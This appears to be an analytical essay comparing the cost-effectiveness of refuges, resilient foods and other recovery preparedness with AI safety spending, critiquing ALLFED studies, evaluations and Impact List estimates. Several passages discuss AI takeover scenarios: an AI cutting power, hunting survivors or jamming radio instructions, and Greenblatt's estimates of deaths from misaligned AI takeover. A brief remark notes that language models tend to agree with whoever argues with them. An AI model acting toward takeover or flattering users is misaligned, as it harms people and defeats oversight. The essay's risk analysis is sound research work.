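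In *Last Line of Defense*, Horn proposes a much cheaper design, an inflatable plastic shelter against mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might not recognise. Fans push filtered air in, so that any leak blows outwards. He expects the first commercial shelter to sell for $39,000 and hold up to four people, and puts the cost of materials at scale below $10,000 per person per year. At the retail price, $1 billion would buy shelters for about 100,000 people, but not their food or the electricity for the fans. The shelters may protect people well against a microbe, but they would do little against an AI system that had cut off the power.

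### What a bunker achieves per dollar

Vasco Grilo, who has worked with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a research organisation, turned Horn's price into an estimate of cost-effectiveness. He needed three inputs:

- **Cost.** He treated Horn's two figures as the 10th and 90th percentiles of a lognormal distribution, a skewed curve often used for quantities that range over several orders of magnitude. He then averaged 1/cost, which comes to 2.51 per billion dollars, equivalent to a cost of $398 million.
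- **Risk.** Forecasters with strong track records had guessed, in a tournament on existential risk, that biological extinction had a 0.01% chance of happening between 2023 and 2100. Scaled down to the bunker's working life, from 2031 to 2050, this is 0.00269%.
- **Effect.** He supposed that the bunker would halve that risk.

The result is

**0.5 × 0.00269% / $398 million ≈ 0.338 basis points per billion dollars**

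or about $3 billion per basis point. This is roughly NunoSempere's ceiling, above which he would reject any project, but it is well below the $20 billion per basis point implied by Open Philanthropy's old valuation.

The cost of $398 million, which comes from averaging 1/cost, is too low for judging a bunker's cost-effectiveness. That method suits a donor who gives a fixed sum towards something divisible, such as plastic shelters, because a lower price buys more of them. Someone who commits to building a bunker has to pay whatever it turns out to cost, so the benefit should be divided by the average cost. In Grilo's distribution the median cost is $2 billion, but a few very expensive outcomes raise the mean to about $10 billion. At $10 billion the bunker achieves only 0.013 basis points per billion dollars ($75 billion per basis point) and no longer meets even Open Philanthropy's old standard.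 A funder who could abandon the project once it looked too expensive would do somewhat better.

Grilo thinks the true figure is far below 0.338, for other reasons. He believes the same forecasters overestimated the risk of extinction from nuclear war by a factor of a million, and suspects they overestimated the risk from biological threats too. If the biological estimate was too high by even a factor of 100, the cost per basis point would be 100 times higher.

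He also doubts that a biological extinction would be existential, since another intelligent species might evolve. To estimate the chance that none does, he takes an average wait of 66 million years, doubles it to allow for further mass extinctions, and assumes that Earth stays habitable for a billion years. The chance of no successor is then e^(−1000/132), or about 0.05%. But the 66 million years comes from a single case, the evolution of humans after the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, which is weak evidence of how long it would usually take. The argument also fails for AI, as Grilo points out, because an AI system that had killed everyone would arguably stop any later species from taking charge of the future.

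He estimates that refuges are even less cost-effective against asteroids and comets, reducing the yearly extinction risk by 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ basis points per trillion dollars. With a population of 8 billion and ten years of protection, this works out to $207 trillion per life saved, about twice the size of the world economy. He accepts that the real figure would be much better, since refuges would also help in disasters that kill fewer people, but he still expects them to fail a government's cost-benefit test by a wide margin.

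Horn answers that a shelter has an advantage over other ways of reducing existential risk because its success depends much less on what other people do. A campaigner for AI legislation needs a government to act, and an alignment researcher may find that the method doesn't work, whereas a well-funded team can build a shelter that keeps out pathogens. This is a fair point about biological disasters, but it is much less certain that a shelter would protect anyone from a hostile AI system.

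### The price of resilience

Resilience measures are much cheaper to start, because the first steps are research and planning. ALLFED (2025) asked for $80,000 to study how people could survive a nuclear war that also destroyed most infrastructure, and about $30,000 to continue a project on adapting cars to supply basic power and transport. *Resilience to Nuclear & Volcanic Winter* favours lobbying governments to prepare for a collapse in food production. It estimates that a campaign would cost about $1 million and that each $100,000 would gain 25,000 disability-adjusted life years (years of healthy life), or one healthy year for every $4. That would be very cheap, but the estimate uses a different measure from basis points, and the benefit depends on lobbyists persuading a government to carry out the expensive preparations.

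| Measure | Price | Whom it is meant to protect |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose-built bunker, with about 20 years of operation | $200 million to $20 billion | A small crew |
| Inflatable shelter, shell only | $39,000 | Up to four people |
| Series of pilots for emergency food production | $10 million to $100 million | Whole populations |
| Lobbying governments to plan for food shortages | About $1 million | One or more countries |
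| One research project on surviving the loss of infrastructure | $80,000 | Whole populations, if someone acts on it |

Only the pilots in the table's third row have a published estimate in basis points that covers society as a whole. In Rethink Priorities' *Speedrun*, a quick investigation from autumn 2022, Marie Buhl considered pilots that would test how fast farmers and companies could scale up food production after a nuclear war filled the sky with smoke. The best candidates seemed to be greenhouses, seaweed and protein extracted from leaves. Successful pilots might persuade governments to adopt emergency food plans, or reveal problems in time to fix them. Better plans would reduce famine, which would reduce fighting over food and the chance that civilisation collapses.

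Her model has these main inputs:

- the pilots cost $10 million to $100 million;
- the chance of a major nuclear war this century is 5% to 26%;
- such a war has a 0.12% to 2% chance of causing an existential catastrophe;
- the pilots have a 15% to 60% chance of getting governments or philanthropists to put strong plans in place;
- those plans would remove 5% to 30% of the risk.

Buhl described the last two as pure intuition. She estimated a cost of about $260 million per basis point, with a 70% interval of $2.2 million to $2.7 billion. That met her team's looser standard of $500 million per basis point, but not its stricter one of $100 million. She thought the project was worth doing, though only about a tenth as cost-effective as developing cheap, high-quality protective equipment for pandemics.

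### Why the interval is so wide

The top of Buhl's interval is about 1,200 times the bottom, partly because the estimate multiplies five uncertain numbers. A basis point costs about $1 million if all five are at the most favourable end of their ranges, and $22 billion if all five are at the least favourable. The chance that a nuclear war leads to an existential catastrophe contributes most to this spread, because the top of its range is 17 times the bottom. In a survey that ALLFED used for its own estimates, researchers' answers for this chance varied even more widely, from 1% to 90%, which is one reason why ALLFED's results are about 100 times more optimistic than Buhl's.

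But the input ranges explain only part of the interval's width. The five inputs are unlikely to all be at their worst at once, and if they are independent, the top of the interval should be only about 100 times the bottom. The rest of the width probably comes from the calculation. Buhl used Guesstimate, a spreadsheet that draws random values for each input, and she got a different answer each time she refreshed it, sometimes a negative one. None of the five ranges includes negative numbers, so the software was presumably drawing some values from outside them. Draws near zero would distort the result most, because dividing a cost by a benefit near zero gives an enormous cost per basis point.

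Buhl dealt with this by refreshing the model 11 times, not counting the negative results, and taking the median. She also warns that "70%" is only a loose description, because she didn't consistently enter 70% intervals for the inputs. She spent 15 to 20 hours on the whole investigation with no background in the subject, and she says the model is probably very inaccurate.

Buhl's estimate also depends on the choice of average. It is $260 million per basis point, but multiplying the midpoints of Buhl's ranges gives about $50 million. The researcher model's $57 million for AI safety comes from multiplying means, so comparing it with Buhl's $260 million would make AI safety look almost five times as cost-effective, when the difference comes from the method.

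Even $260 million may be too low. Buhl counts the cost of the pilots but not of the preparation that governments would then have to pay for, and ALLFED estimates that training alone would cost $10 billion to $100 billion. She also mentions that governments with a good food plan might try less hard to avoid a war. But she counted only the benefits in a nuclear winter, and the same plans could help after a volcanic eruption or a widespread crop disease.

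### What would have to change for AI

None of these figures is for an AI catastrophe. Grilo's bunker is for pandemics, Buhl's pilots are for nuclear winter, and neither analysis covers loss of control of AI. Their models can still be reused with different inputs.

| Input | Grilo's bunker | Buhl's food pilots | For loss of control of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the disaster | 0.00269% over about 20 years | 5% to 26% this century | p, the chance of losing control |
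| Share of cases in which preparation could help | Not separated | Not separated | a, the share that is reversible |
| Whether the preparation survives | Part of the assumed halving | Not separated | s, possibly against an adversary |
| What it adds | Halves the risk | 15% to 60% chance of plans that remove 5% to 30% of the risk | r, the added chance of regaining control |
| Value of success | A full future | A full future | g, possibly less than a full future |

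The first change greatly favours the bunker. If the chance of losing control of AI over the same 20 years were 5%, an illustrative figure, it would be about 1,900 times the biological risk in Grilo's calculation. The bunker would then be 1,900 times as cost-effective if it still halved the risk, but there is little reason to expect that. After a loss of control, the AI system could search for survivors and would still be there when the crew came out, whereas people who outlast a pathogen can leave the bunker and start again in an empty world.

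So a·s·r·g has to replace the 50%, and it could be very small. The bunker would do worse against AI than in Grilo's biological estimate only if this product were below 0.027%. If it were 1%, a $2 billion bunker would gain 5 basis points of the future's value at $400 million per basis point, and a $10 billion bunker would gain the same amount at $2 billion per basis point. The cost of the bunker would probably change as well, because securing the air intakes is optional for a pandemic shelter, but a bunker meant to survive an intelligent opponent would need that and probably concealment too.

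The food estimate needs a different kind of change. In a nuclear winter, crops fail because it is dark and cold. If an AI system brought down the electricity grid, the sun would still shine, but farmers would soon run short of fuel, fertiliser and working pumps, and lorries would stop delivering. Farming without industry would therefore matter more than in Buhl's scenario, and greenhouses less. Buhl left cyberattacks on food infrastructure out of her model because she thought them very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe and because many pilots wouldn't be designed for them. ALLFED's projects on lost infrastructure are closer to what an AI catastrophe would require, and ALLFED names AI-enabled cyberattacks as a possible cause. However, it gives no separate estimate in basis points for these projects.

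Even a perfect food plan might achieve less after a loss of control than after a nuclear war. In Buhl's scenario, hunger would cause the collapse, so food prevents it. People who had lost control of AI would need food too, but they would also need a way to regain control. Buhl expects good plans to remove 5% to 30% of the risk, which is therefore probably too high a value for r.

### What donors now spend on recovery

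Very little philanthropic money goes to recovery preparedness. ALLFED describes itself as the only organisation devoted exclusively to preventing a global collapse of the food system in disasters such as nuclear winter. It faced a serious funding shortfall in 2025, after the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had provided most of its income for years, shifted towards AI safety. In *ALLFED emergency appeal*, Denkenberger asked for $800,000 to avoid halving the budget, which suggests a full budget of about $1.6 million a year. The appeal fell short, and by late 2025 ALLFED had halved its team and programmes and needed another $400,000 to keep its core work going for a year.

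ALLFED attributes this to a general retreat from "what if prevention fails?" work since 2024, as most funders of work on global catastrophes turned to AI safety, AI policy and biological risks from AI. Open Philanthropy never gave it a grant, although it did give about $3 million to a team at Penn State University working on emergency food. Nobody seems to have published a total for the field, but these sums suggest a few million dollars a year, against the $500 million to $800 million that the largest funders were on course to give to AI safety in 2026. (Governments also pay for civil defence and food reserves, which this leaves out.)

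In 2022, Buhl reasonably counted the existing organisations as a reason not to start another. The case for giving to the field has become stronger since then, because other donors have left and the next dollar should achieve more. New donations could pay for a project that ALLFED planned but had to put on hold.

### What "AI resilience" programmes pay for

Much larger sums go to programmes called "AI resilience", but the name can mean something closer to prevention than to recovery. Founders Pledge's *Building global resilience to AI risks* uses the word much as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues do, for keeping a global catastrophe from becoming an existential one. The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, uses it for nearly everything that might reduce harm from AI. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* lists the foundation programme's four initial areas as biological threats,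 cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. It compares the work to fire brigades and building codes, and doesn't mention refuges, emergency food or plans for regaining control.

Work on AI model safety is prevention, since it covers alignment research and independent testing. Work on young people has no obvious use after a loss of control. Cybersecurity is mainly prevention, although a power grid that is harder to break into might keep running longer during an attack. The biological work seems most likely to help survivors, because it includes protective equipment, cleaner indoor air and medical countermeasures, which would be useful if an AI system released a pathogen. It also includes measures to stop people from making pathogens.

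Zaremba wrote that the OpenAI Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in AI resilience grants, and that summer Inside Philanthropy (2026) also described them as being finalised. In early November, none of the ten latest items on the foundation's *News* page announced them. Without a list of grants, nobody outside the foundation can say how much of the money would help after a catastrophe. As an invented example, if the four areas received equal shares and a third of the biological money went to equipment and clean air, about $11 million, or 8% of the total, would help. Even that would be several times ALLFED's yearly budget.

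The foundation could afford far more. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes its tax filing, which values its assets at about $167 billion at the end of 2025. It gave away about $41 million that year. According to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), it has since approved $1 billion in grants within eight months and paid out several hundred million. It has also pledged $25 billion in the longer term to AI resilience and curing diseases, but has not said how it will divide the money between them.

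OpenAI, the company, has a programme separate from the foundation's. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), it committed $1 billion to help water utilities, grid operators, local governments and small banks find and fix weaknesses in their software. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* points out that the money is credit for OpenAI's own products, so the programme probably costs the company less than $1 billion. OpenAI wants recipients to use all the credit within six months.

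This is cyber defence, and some of its benefits would last. A utility that repairs its control software this winter will still have the repair if someone loses control of an AI system in five years. But the service depends on OpenAI's models, data centres and a working internet connection. After a loss of control, a water engineer might have none of these, or have good reason not to trust the models.

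## Published comparisons of resilience spending with AI safety spending

Two peer-reviewed studies compare resilience spending directly with AI safety spending. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) covers disasters that shut down electricity and industry, such as extreme solar storms, high-altitude nuclear explosions and coordinated cyberattacks. The same four researchers' 2022 study of resilient foods, which contains the researcher model of AI safety, covers disasters that ruin harvests, above all nuclear winter. In both studies, they conclude that the next dollar would do more good if spent on resilience than on AI safety.

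The studies use Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random values for the uncertain inputs thousands of times. Each study has two versions, one combining Denkenberger's inputs with a poll or survey and the other using inputs from Anders Sandberg, then at the Future of Humanity Institute. Every version compares resilience spending with a dollar spent on AI safety after the field has spent $3 billion.

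### What the programmes would pay for

The 2021 programme would prepare people to live without industry. They would fertilise fields with wood ash, plant more beans and potatoes, and hitch cars to horses or cattle. Denkenberger and colleagues budget $5 million for a radio network to send people instructions. It would have ten large shortwave stations that can reach across oceans, and 4,000 receivers that can print the instructions when connected to a laptop and printer. About 80% of the world's population would live within 40 km of a receiver, roughly a day's journey without motor vehicles.

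The rest of the money would pay for writing the instructions, testing them on untrained people and helping governments plan where everyone would go. The whole programme would cost about $30 million in Denkenberger's version and $50 million in Sandberg's. Protecting the world's electricity grids against solar storms and nuclear electromagnetic pulses would cost around $100 billion, so the programme is a cheap backup in case nobody protects them.

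The 2022 programme would develop foods that need little or no sunlight, such as mushrooms and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. Research and planning would cost $80 million in the survey version and $40 million in Sandberg's. As a rough check, Denkenberger and colleagues note that a pilot plant for a new chemical process commonly costs $1 million to $20 million. Neither budget includes the cost of producing food after the disaster.

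### The results

The table shows the mean cost-effectiveness of resilience spending divided by that of AI safety spending. The percentage in brackets is the share of simulation runs in which resilience spending was more cost-effective.

| Version | Last dollar of the programme | Average dollar | Next dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, Denkenberger and poll | 20 (88%) | 100 (95%) | 5,000 (over 99%) |
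| 2021, Sandberg | 0.05 (50%) | 0.2 (76%) | 20 (99%) |
| 2022, survey | 6 (84%) | 20 (92%) | 400 (98%) |
| 2022, Sandberg | 3 (93%) | 10 (97%) | 100 (99%) |

The preprint of the 2022 study still has an earlier abstract, which gives 86% and 95% for the last dollar. Denkenberger and colleagues give 84% and 93% in the journal abstract, and these match the results in the body of the paper. For Sandberg's last dollar, the body gives a ratio of 3 in one place and 4 in another. Logarithmic returns imply about 2.7, so 3 is probably right.

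The three columns differ so much because returns are logarithmic. People had spent only about $100,000 on preparing for a loss of industry, so the next dollar achieves 300 times as much as the 30-millionth. Earlier spending on resilient foods was just under $1 million. The results near 99% therefore reflect the small size of the field more than the quality of the programmes.

The ratios also go out of date as spending on resilient foods grows. The 2022 ratios for the next dollar would fall from 400 and 100 to about 50 and 12 if cumulative spending had since grown to a hypothetical $8 million.

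### Even odds, but a twentieth of the benefit

In Sandberg's 2021 version, the last dollar spent on resilience has an even chance of being more cost-effective than AI safety spending, but its mean benefit is 0.05 times as large. These results can both hold if AI safety has a small chance of a very large benefit, which raises its mean. Suppose one investment always pays $10, while another pays $5 half the time, $15 in 49% of cases and $19,000 in the remaining 1%. The first investment pays more half the time, but its average payout is about a twentieth of the second's.

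In the model, the midpoint between the published 5th and 95th percentiles, on a logarithmic scale, is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ of the future's value for the last dollar spent on resilience and 2 × 10⁻¹³ for a dollar spent on AI safety. These are nearly equal, so either can easily come out higher in a given draw. But the range for AI safety is much wider, with a 95th percentile about 600 times its 5th, compared with 80 times for resilience, and a few very high draws pull its mean far above its midpoint.

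A donor who wants to do the most expected good should compare mean cost-effectiveness, if the means are sound. There is reason to doubt the mean for AI safety. Based on the published ratios, it is about 10⁻¹¹ per dollar, roughly twice the 95th percentile, so fewer than one in twenty draws reach it.

The cause is probably that the model divides by the number of AI safety researchers. In the 2022 study, this number follows a normal distribution with a 5th percentile of 90 and a 95th percentile of 1,000. About 2% of that distribution is below zero, and a draw close to zero, such as three researchers, makes each researcher look extremely productive.

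If the cost-effectiveness of AI safety instead followed a lognormal distribution with the same two percentiles, its mean would be about 1.4 × 10⁻¹². On Sandberg's estimates, the ratio for the last dollar spent on resilience would then rise from 0.05 to about 0.3, and the average dollar would be more cost-effective than AI safety spending instead of less. The same correction would raise the 2022 ratios about tenfold. If the researchers' inputs are right, comparing the published means probably makes AI safety look too good.

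### Where the inputs come from

The inputs below are means for the full-scale disaster in each study. The last row is the programme's cost divided by the product of the first four rows.

| Input | 2021, Denkenberger and poll | 2021, Sandberg | 2022, survey | 2022, Sandberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of the disaster | 0.3% | 0.09% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Years the preparation stays useful | 25 | 20 | 20 | 75 |
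| Share of humanity's potential the disaster would destroy | 16% | 7% | 42% | 7% |
| Share of that loss the programme would prevent | 40% | 3% | 30% | 20% |
| Cost of the programme | $30 million | $50 million | $80 million | $40 million |
| Resulting cost per basis point | $0.6 million | $130 million | $0.5 million | $0.8 million |

Both studies also include smaller disasters that remove about 10% of industry or food production. Including these roughly doubles the estimated benefit of resilience spending in the versions that use a poll or survey, but adds very little in Sandberg's version. He thinks such a disaster would destroy at most about 0.1% of humanity's potential, while the survey's mean estimate is 13%.

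For the loss of industry, the two versions' estimates differ by a factor of about 200. They disagree most about how much of the damage the programme would prevent, which is 3% in Sandberg's version and 40% in the other. For the smaller disasters, Sandberg raised his figure only to 5%, reasoning that unaffected regions could send help.

The 40% comes from a poll of an audience at a 2018 effective altruism conference in San Francisco, taken just after a presentation on the subject. Respondents estimated how much of humanity's potential a global loss of industry would destroy, first with current preparation and then after about $30 million of spending. They chose from four ranges: below 0.1%, 0.1% to 1%, 1% to 10%, and 10% to 100%. The researchers recorded each answer as roughly the geometric mean of its range, so the top two ranges became 3% and 30%.

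These ranges are too coarse to measure a programme's effect. Someone who thought the money would cut the loss from 60% to 20% would choose the same range twice, and the poll would record no benefit. Someone who thought it would cut the loss from 11% to 9% would move down a range, and the poll would record a tenfold improvement. The errors go both ways, so the true average could be higher or lower than 40%, and the figure is weak evidence.

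The survey behind the 2022 study let people give exact percentages, but very few did. ALLFED sent it to 32 researchers who work on global catastrophes, and eight replied. Four of the eight were affiliated with ALLFED, and two co-wrote the study. Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge that the affiliates would probably overestimate both the harm from nuclear war and the benefit of resilient foods. They defend including the survey by saying it represents more views than their own.

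The two 2022 estimates are close, at $0.5 million and $0.8 million per basis point, partly by coincidence. Sandberg thinks a nuclear war would do only a sixth as much long-term damage as the survey's respondents expect, but two of his other assumptions offset this difference. He halves the cost, and he assumes that the preparation stays useful for 75 years because industrial equipment takes about that long to replace.

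Sandberg's version assumes that resilient foods will stay useful for 75 years, which is hard to reconcile with the AI risk on the other side of the comparison. Denkenberger and colleagues note that advanced AI would end that usefulness early, either by destroying humanity or by improving technology so much that food shortages are no longer a threat. If such AI arrives within ten years, Sandberg's published ratio for the last dollar falls from 3 to 0.4, which favors AI safety. The survey version assumes only 20 years of usefulness, so its ratio falls less, from 6 to 3. The growth of the AI safety field shifts the comparison back toward resilient foods, because each additional researcher now achieves less than the model assumes.

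### Two different disasters

None of these ratios compares preventing an AI catastrophe with recovering from one, so they depend on how likely each disaster is. If AI is expected to destroy 50% of the future's expected value, instead of the 2022 study's 5.4%, the benefit of AI safety is about nine times larger, and the last-dollar ratios of 6 and 3 fall to roughly 0.6 and 0.3.

Both studies also treat an AI catastrophe as extinction or an irrecoverable loss, which amounts to setting *a*, the reversible share of the risk, to zero in the comparison formula. Under that assumption, food stores and radios are worthless after a loss of control, however useful they are in a nuclear winter. Neither study therefore estimates what preparation would do if an AI catastrophe were reversible.

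The 2021 study by Denkenberger and colleagues mentions AI only once, listing a deliberate shutdown of electricity to stop a rogue AI system among the possible causes of a global loss of industry. It doesn't give this a separate probability. Sandberg's yearly chance of 0.09% for all causes together adds up to about 1.8% over 20 years. If a deliberate worldwide shutdown had a 1% chance over those years, and his figure did not already include it, the programme would become about 55% more valuable. Preparing for such a shutdown would be true recovery preparedness, since people would need food and water while they regained control.

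But other parts of the model would have to change. An AI system that survived the shutdown might interfere with the radio network afterwards, which a solar storm would not do. The proposed receivers cannot transmit, so a village with one could not easily check who was sending the instructions. The 3% and 40% figures also measure only how much of the damage from losing industry the programme would prevent, not whether the shutdown would work.

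Denkenberger and colleagues mention other ways the two risks interact. A nuclear war might destroy the factories that make advanced chips, which would delay dangerous AI, or increase the pressure to use autonomous systems, which might make dangerous AI more likely. The paper leaves these effects out because modelling them properly would have taken up a large part of it.

### What the evaluators objected to

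The Unjournal, which publishes expert evaluations of research, chose the 2022 study for its first evaluation. david_reinstein (2023), in *Unjournal's 1st eval is up*, names the three evaluators. Alex Bates, a cost-effectiveness analyst, gave the study an overall rating of 40 out of 100. Scott Janzwood, a political scientist, gave it 65, and Anca Hanea, who specialises in probabilistic models and expert judgement, gave it 80.

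Bates thought the topic extremely important but objected to using AI safety as the benchmark. A mediocre case for resilient foods could look excellent next to a poor model of AI safety, and nobody could tell from a ratio whether both programmes do harm. He wanted a comparison with doing nothing, which would have to account for what companies would do anyway. Soaring food prices after a nuclear war would give them a strong reason to produce resilient foods.

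Denkenberger and colleagues replied that they could have used Open Philanthropy's old valuation of $200 trillion for saving the world, had it been available in time. Their median estimate was 500 basis points per billion dollars, or $2 million per basis point, which is 10,000 times as cost-effective as that valuation requires. This is an absolute figure, but it comes from the same survey, so it doesn't help a reader who distrusts the inputs. It also doesn't account for what companies would do without the programme. They argue in the study that firms already developing such foods aren't planning for global catastrophes, which is a reason to expect some added benefit but doesn't show how much.

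Bates also objected that the benefits might not grow steadily with spending. He understood the programme as inventing a food for about $86 million, in which case the first $85 million might achieve nothing and the next dollar would be worthless on its own. The authors replied that the money would pay for separate pieces of research, planning and piloting, some of them cheap, and pointed to recent progress in working out which foods to prioritise.

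Their answer makes it plausible that small sums can help, but it doesn't establish logarithmic returns, and the results for the next dollar spent depend almost entirely on them. Bates also called it "prima facie absurd" that $86 million could prevent around 40% of the impact of a full-scale nuclear war, because the budget had nothing for raw materials or distribution. The authors conceded that their cost estimate was probably too low and said they had since raised it.

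A higher programme cost lowers the ratio for the last dollar much more than the ratio for the next dollar. If the programme costs $1 billion instead of $100 million and achieves the same, the last-dollar ratio in the survey version drops from 6 to about 0.4, making AI safety more cost-effective. The next-dollar ratio drops only from 400 to about 270, because with logarithmic returns the first few million dollars remain highly cost-effective even if the whole programme becomes ten times as expensive. The next-dollar estimate therefore barely reflects the evaluators' most serious complaint about costs, which is a reason to trust it less.

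Bates also criticised the lack of a discount rate, which would give less weight to costs and benefits in the distant future. The authors agreed that this deserved more work. Changing the weight given to future people's welfare would affect both sides of the comparison, but perhaps unequally, because the disasters could happen at different times.

Bates remarked that Sandberg's version was effectively another survey with one respondent, who was also an author. The authors said that Sandberg had not seen the survey version's inputs. He is therefore unlikely to have matched them deliberately, although people in such a small field will have read many of the same estimates.

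The authors had checked how many inputs they must set to pessimistic values before an extra dollar is more cost-effective when spent on AI safety than on resilience. It took three in the 2022 survey version and five in Sandberg's 2022 version, compared with seven and four in the corresponding 2021 versions. Bates found this a clever way to present the uncertainty. However, the pessimistic values never go beyond the 5th or 95th percentile of the researchers' own ranges, so the test is of little use to someone who thinks a whole range is wrong. Hanea added that the authors had not tested other model structures. They replied that an earlier version had counted only a collapse of civilisation without recovery, and that they had since included other ways a disaster could damage the future.

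Janzwood worried that policymakers would misread a figure like 84% as the result of some kind of experiment. That could happen with the summary on ALLFED's website, where Denkenberger and colleagues state a confidence of "at least 84%" and suggest that resilient foods should be a top priority. But 84% is the lowest result across different dollars of spending and versions of the model, not a lower limit on how confident anyone should be. In the paper, they warn that uncertainty about the model and the far future significantly reduces their overall confidence.

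### The authors' interests and moral hazard

Three of the four authors are associated with ALLFED, which could receive some of the money they recommend spending. Janzwood thought their disclosure was sufficient, since people who know a subject well enough to study it deeply often have a stake in it. He disclosed that Sandberg was a friend and had served on his doctoral committee. The authors' stake matters more here than it would in a study based on measurements, because they and their colleagues supplied so many of the inputs, but it doesn't make the conclusion wrong.

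Bates judged it premature to move money from AI risk to resilient foods based on this study alone. Denkenberger and colleagues replied that they had wanted to encourage investment in resilient foods, not to divert it from AI safety. But the study suggests that resilient foods should receive more money than AI safety in the near term, partly because AI safety was then getting about $10 million a year. The largest funders now give AI safety at least fifty times as much, so this reason no longer applies.

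Denkenberger and colleagues also assume that preparation would do little to encourage risk-taking. In the 2022 study, this *moral hazard* reduces the benefit of preparing for nuclear war by 4% in the survey version and by 0.4% in Sandberg's. They check these numbers against the Cold War. When scientists warned of nuclear winter, the expected death toll rose about tenfold, while nuclear arsenals shrank by about 20%. Because countries gave up their less destructive warheads, the potential damage fell by perhaps 10%. They derive a loss of about 1% from this small response to a tenfold change in perceived danger.

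This is an ingenious use of limited evidence, but it measures changes in the size of arsenals, not in leaders' willingness to risk war. That limitation matters more for programmes that prevent less damage. A programme that prevents 30% of the long-term damage from a war still does good unless it makes war 43% more likely. Sandberg's programme for the loss of industry prevents only 3% of the damage, so a 3.1% relative increase in the chance of disaster would cancel the benefit. He set moral hazard to exactly zero for that programme. In the other 2021 version, moral hazard averages zero because grid owners might neglect protection, but terrorists might also see less point in an attack.

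The same arithmetic applies to recovery from an AI catastrophe. If preparation reduces the expected loss from a failure by 1%, it does net harm if it makes the failure more than about 1% likelier in relative terms, for example because a company takes slightly more risk with a new system. Moral hazard is therefore most likely to outweigh the benefits of small programmes, unless they are too small for the people taking the risks to notice.

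### Impact List and the 2026 exchange

A more recent comparison, from the website Impact List, gives the opposite ranking. The site ranks wealthy philanthropists by the expected effect of their donations, using cost-effectiveness estimates that its creator produces largely with language models. Users can replace the estimates with their own. In 2026 the site put AI safety at about $1.2 million per microprobability, or $120 million per basis point. It had originally classed ALLFED as disaster relief.

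Denkenberger objected to that classification. He argued that ALLFED belonged closer to work on existential risk from AI, because its main donor gave to benefit the long-term future and because some of its work concerns dangers that AI could make worse, including extreme pandemics. The site's creator agreed that ALLFED needed its own analysis, but thought a donor's motives should not affect the analysis. In July 2026 he had models from OpenAI and Anthropic write one with little guidance.

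Their analysis starts from Buhl's estimate for food pilots, $260 million per basis point, and divides their cost-effectiveness by three. This gives $780 million per basis point, or $7.8 million per microprobability, which makes AI safety about 6.5 times as cost-effective. The analysis also includes a twofold adjustment for ALLFED's broader resilience work, but even if this adjustment favours ALLFED, AI safety remains more than three times as cost-effective. In the 2022 study, resilient foods were 3 to 6 times as cost-effective as AI safety for the last dollar, and 100 to 400 times for the next.

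The reversal comes almost entirely from the resilience estimates. Impact List's estimate of $120 million per basis point for AI safety lies between the $57 million and $220 million that the 2022 study's inputs give, depending on the type of average. But its $780 million estimate for resilient foods is about 400 times the $2 million estimate that Denkenberger and his co-authors gave the Unjournal.

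Even this ranking could easily change. If the analysis started from $50 million, the figure based on the midpoints of Buhl's ranges, the same threefold discount would produce $150 million, close to the figure for AI safety, and a twofold adjustment in ALLFED's favour would put resilience slightly ahead. The models' analysis is also not independent evidence, because it only reweights Buhl's quick investigation.

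Denkenberger took a milder position in the exchange than in his papers. He pointed out that the peer-reviewed estimates give a high probability that ALLFED's work is more cost-effective than AI safety work, but accepted that outside analyses rated the two as closer to equal, so he thought it reasonable for the site to give them the same figure. He also argued that work on the worst nuclear wars and pandemics has long-term value even if they wouldn't cause a long collapse of civilisation, because such a disaster could lead to global totalitarianism or to worse values in later AI systems.

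That last argument could make resilience considerably more valuable, but the effect is hard to quantify, and the argument applies to preventing those wars and pandemics as well as to surviving them. The site's creator was considering a form through which anyone could submit objections for the models to assess, but he worried that people could exploit it because language models tend to agree with whoever is arguing with them.

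## How much of the risk is a loss of control that could be reversed

Recovery preparedness can help people regain control only if the loss is reversible, so its value depends on *a*, the reversible share of loss-of-control risk. Most published estimates are of the share of people who would survive, which is a different quantity. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a takeover by misaligned AI systems would kill about 50% of people in expectation and would have a 25% chance of causing human extinction. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, but he explains how he reached these figures.

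### Where the 50% comes from

Greenblatt thinks the largest source of extinction risk is industrial expansion. AI systems that held all the power might build so much industry that they boiled the oceans or took the planet apart for materials. People would die as a side effect unless the systems had some reason to keep them alive. A very weak reason could be enough, because sparing humanity would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the systems could eventually reach.

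He gives an 85% chance that the systems have at least a weak reason to spare people, either because they care slightly about them or because another powerful party, such as an alien civilisation, would reward the systems for doing so. He puts a 20% chance on a weak reason failing, for example because the systems are impatient or are racing each other. That leaves a 0.85 × 0.8 = 68% chance that people are spared, which he rounds to 70%. He then raises it slightly because some systems might care a lot about people or have no wish to expand quickly. The result is a 25% chance that expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

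The takeover itself could also kill people. AI systems might find mass killing useful for winning or staying in power, and earlier failed takeover attempts could cause many deaths too. If expansion doesn't cause extinction, Greenblatt expects these causes to kill about 25% of people, with a 5% chance of extinction. The systems might also actively want people dead, or want to alter them so drastically that he counts it as death. He gives this an 8% chance of causing many deaths and a 4% chance of extinction.

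The three extinction figures add up to 24%, or roughly 25%. In the remaining 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, so total expected deaths are

**25% + 75% × 35% ≈ 51%**

The 85% matters most, and nobody has data on it. One commenter on the notes couldn't put it above 10–15%. Using 12.5% instead lowers the chance that a weak reason exists and works from 68% to 10%, and expansion then kills most people in about nine out of ten takeovers.

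### Why surviving is different from recovering

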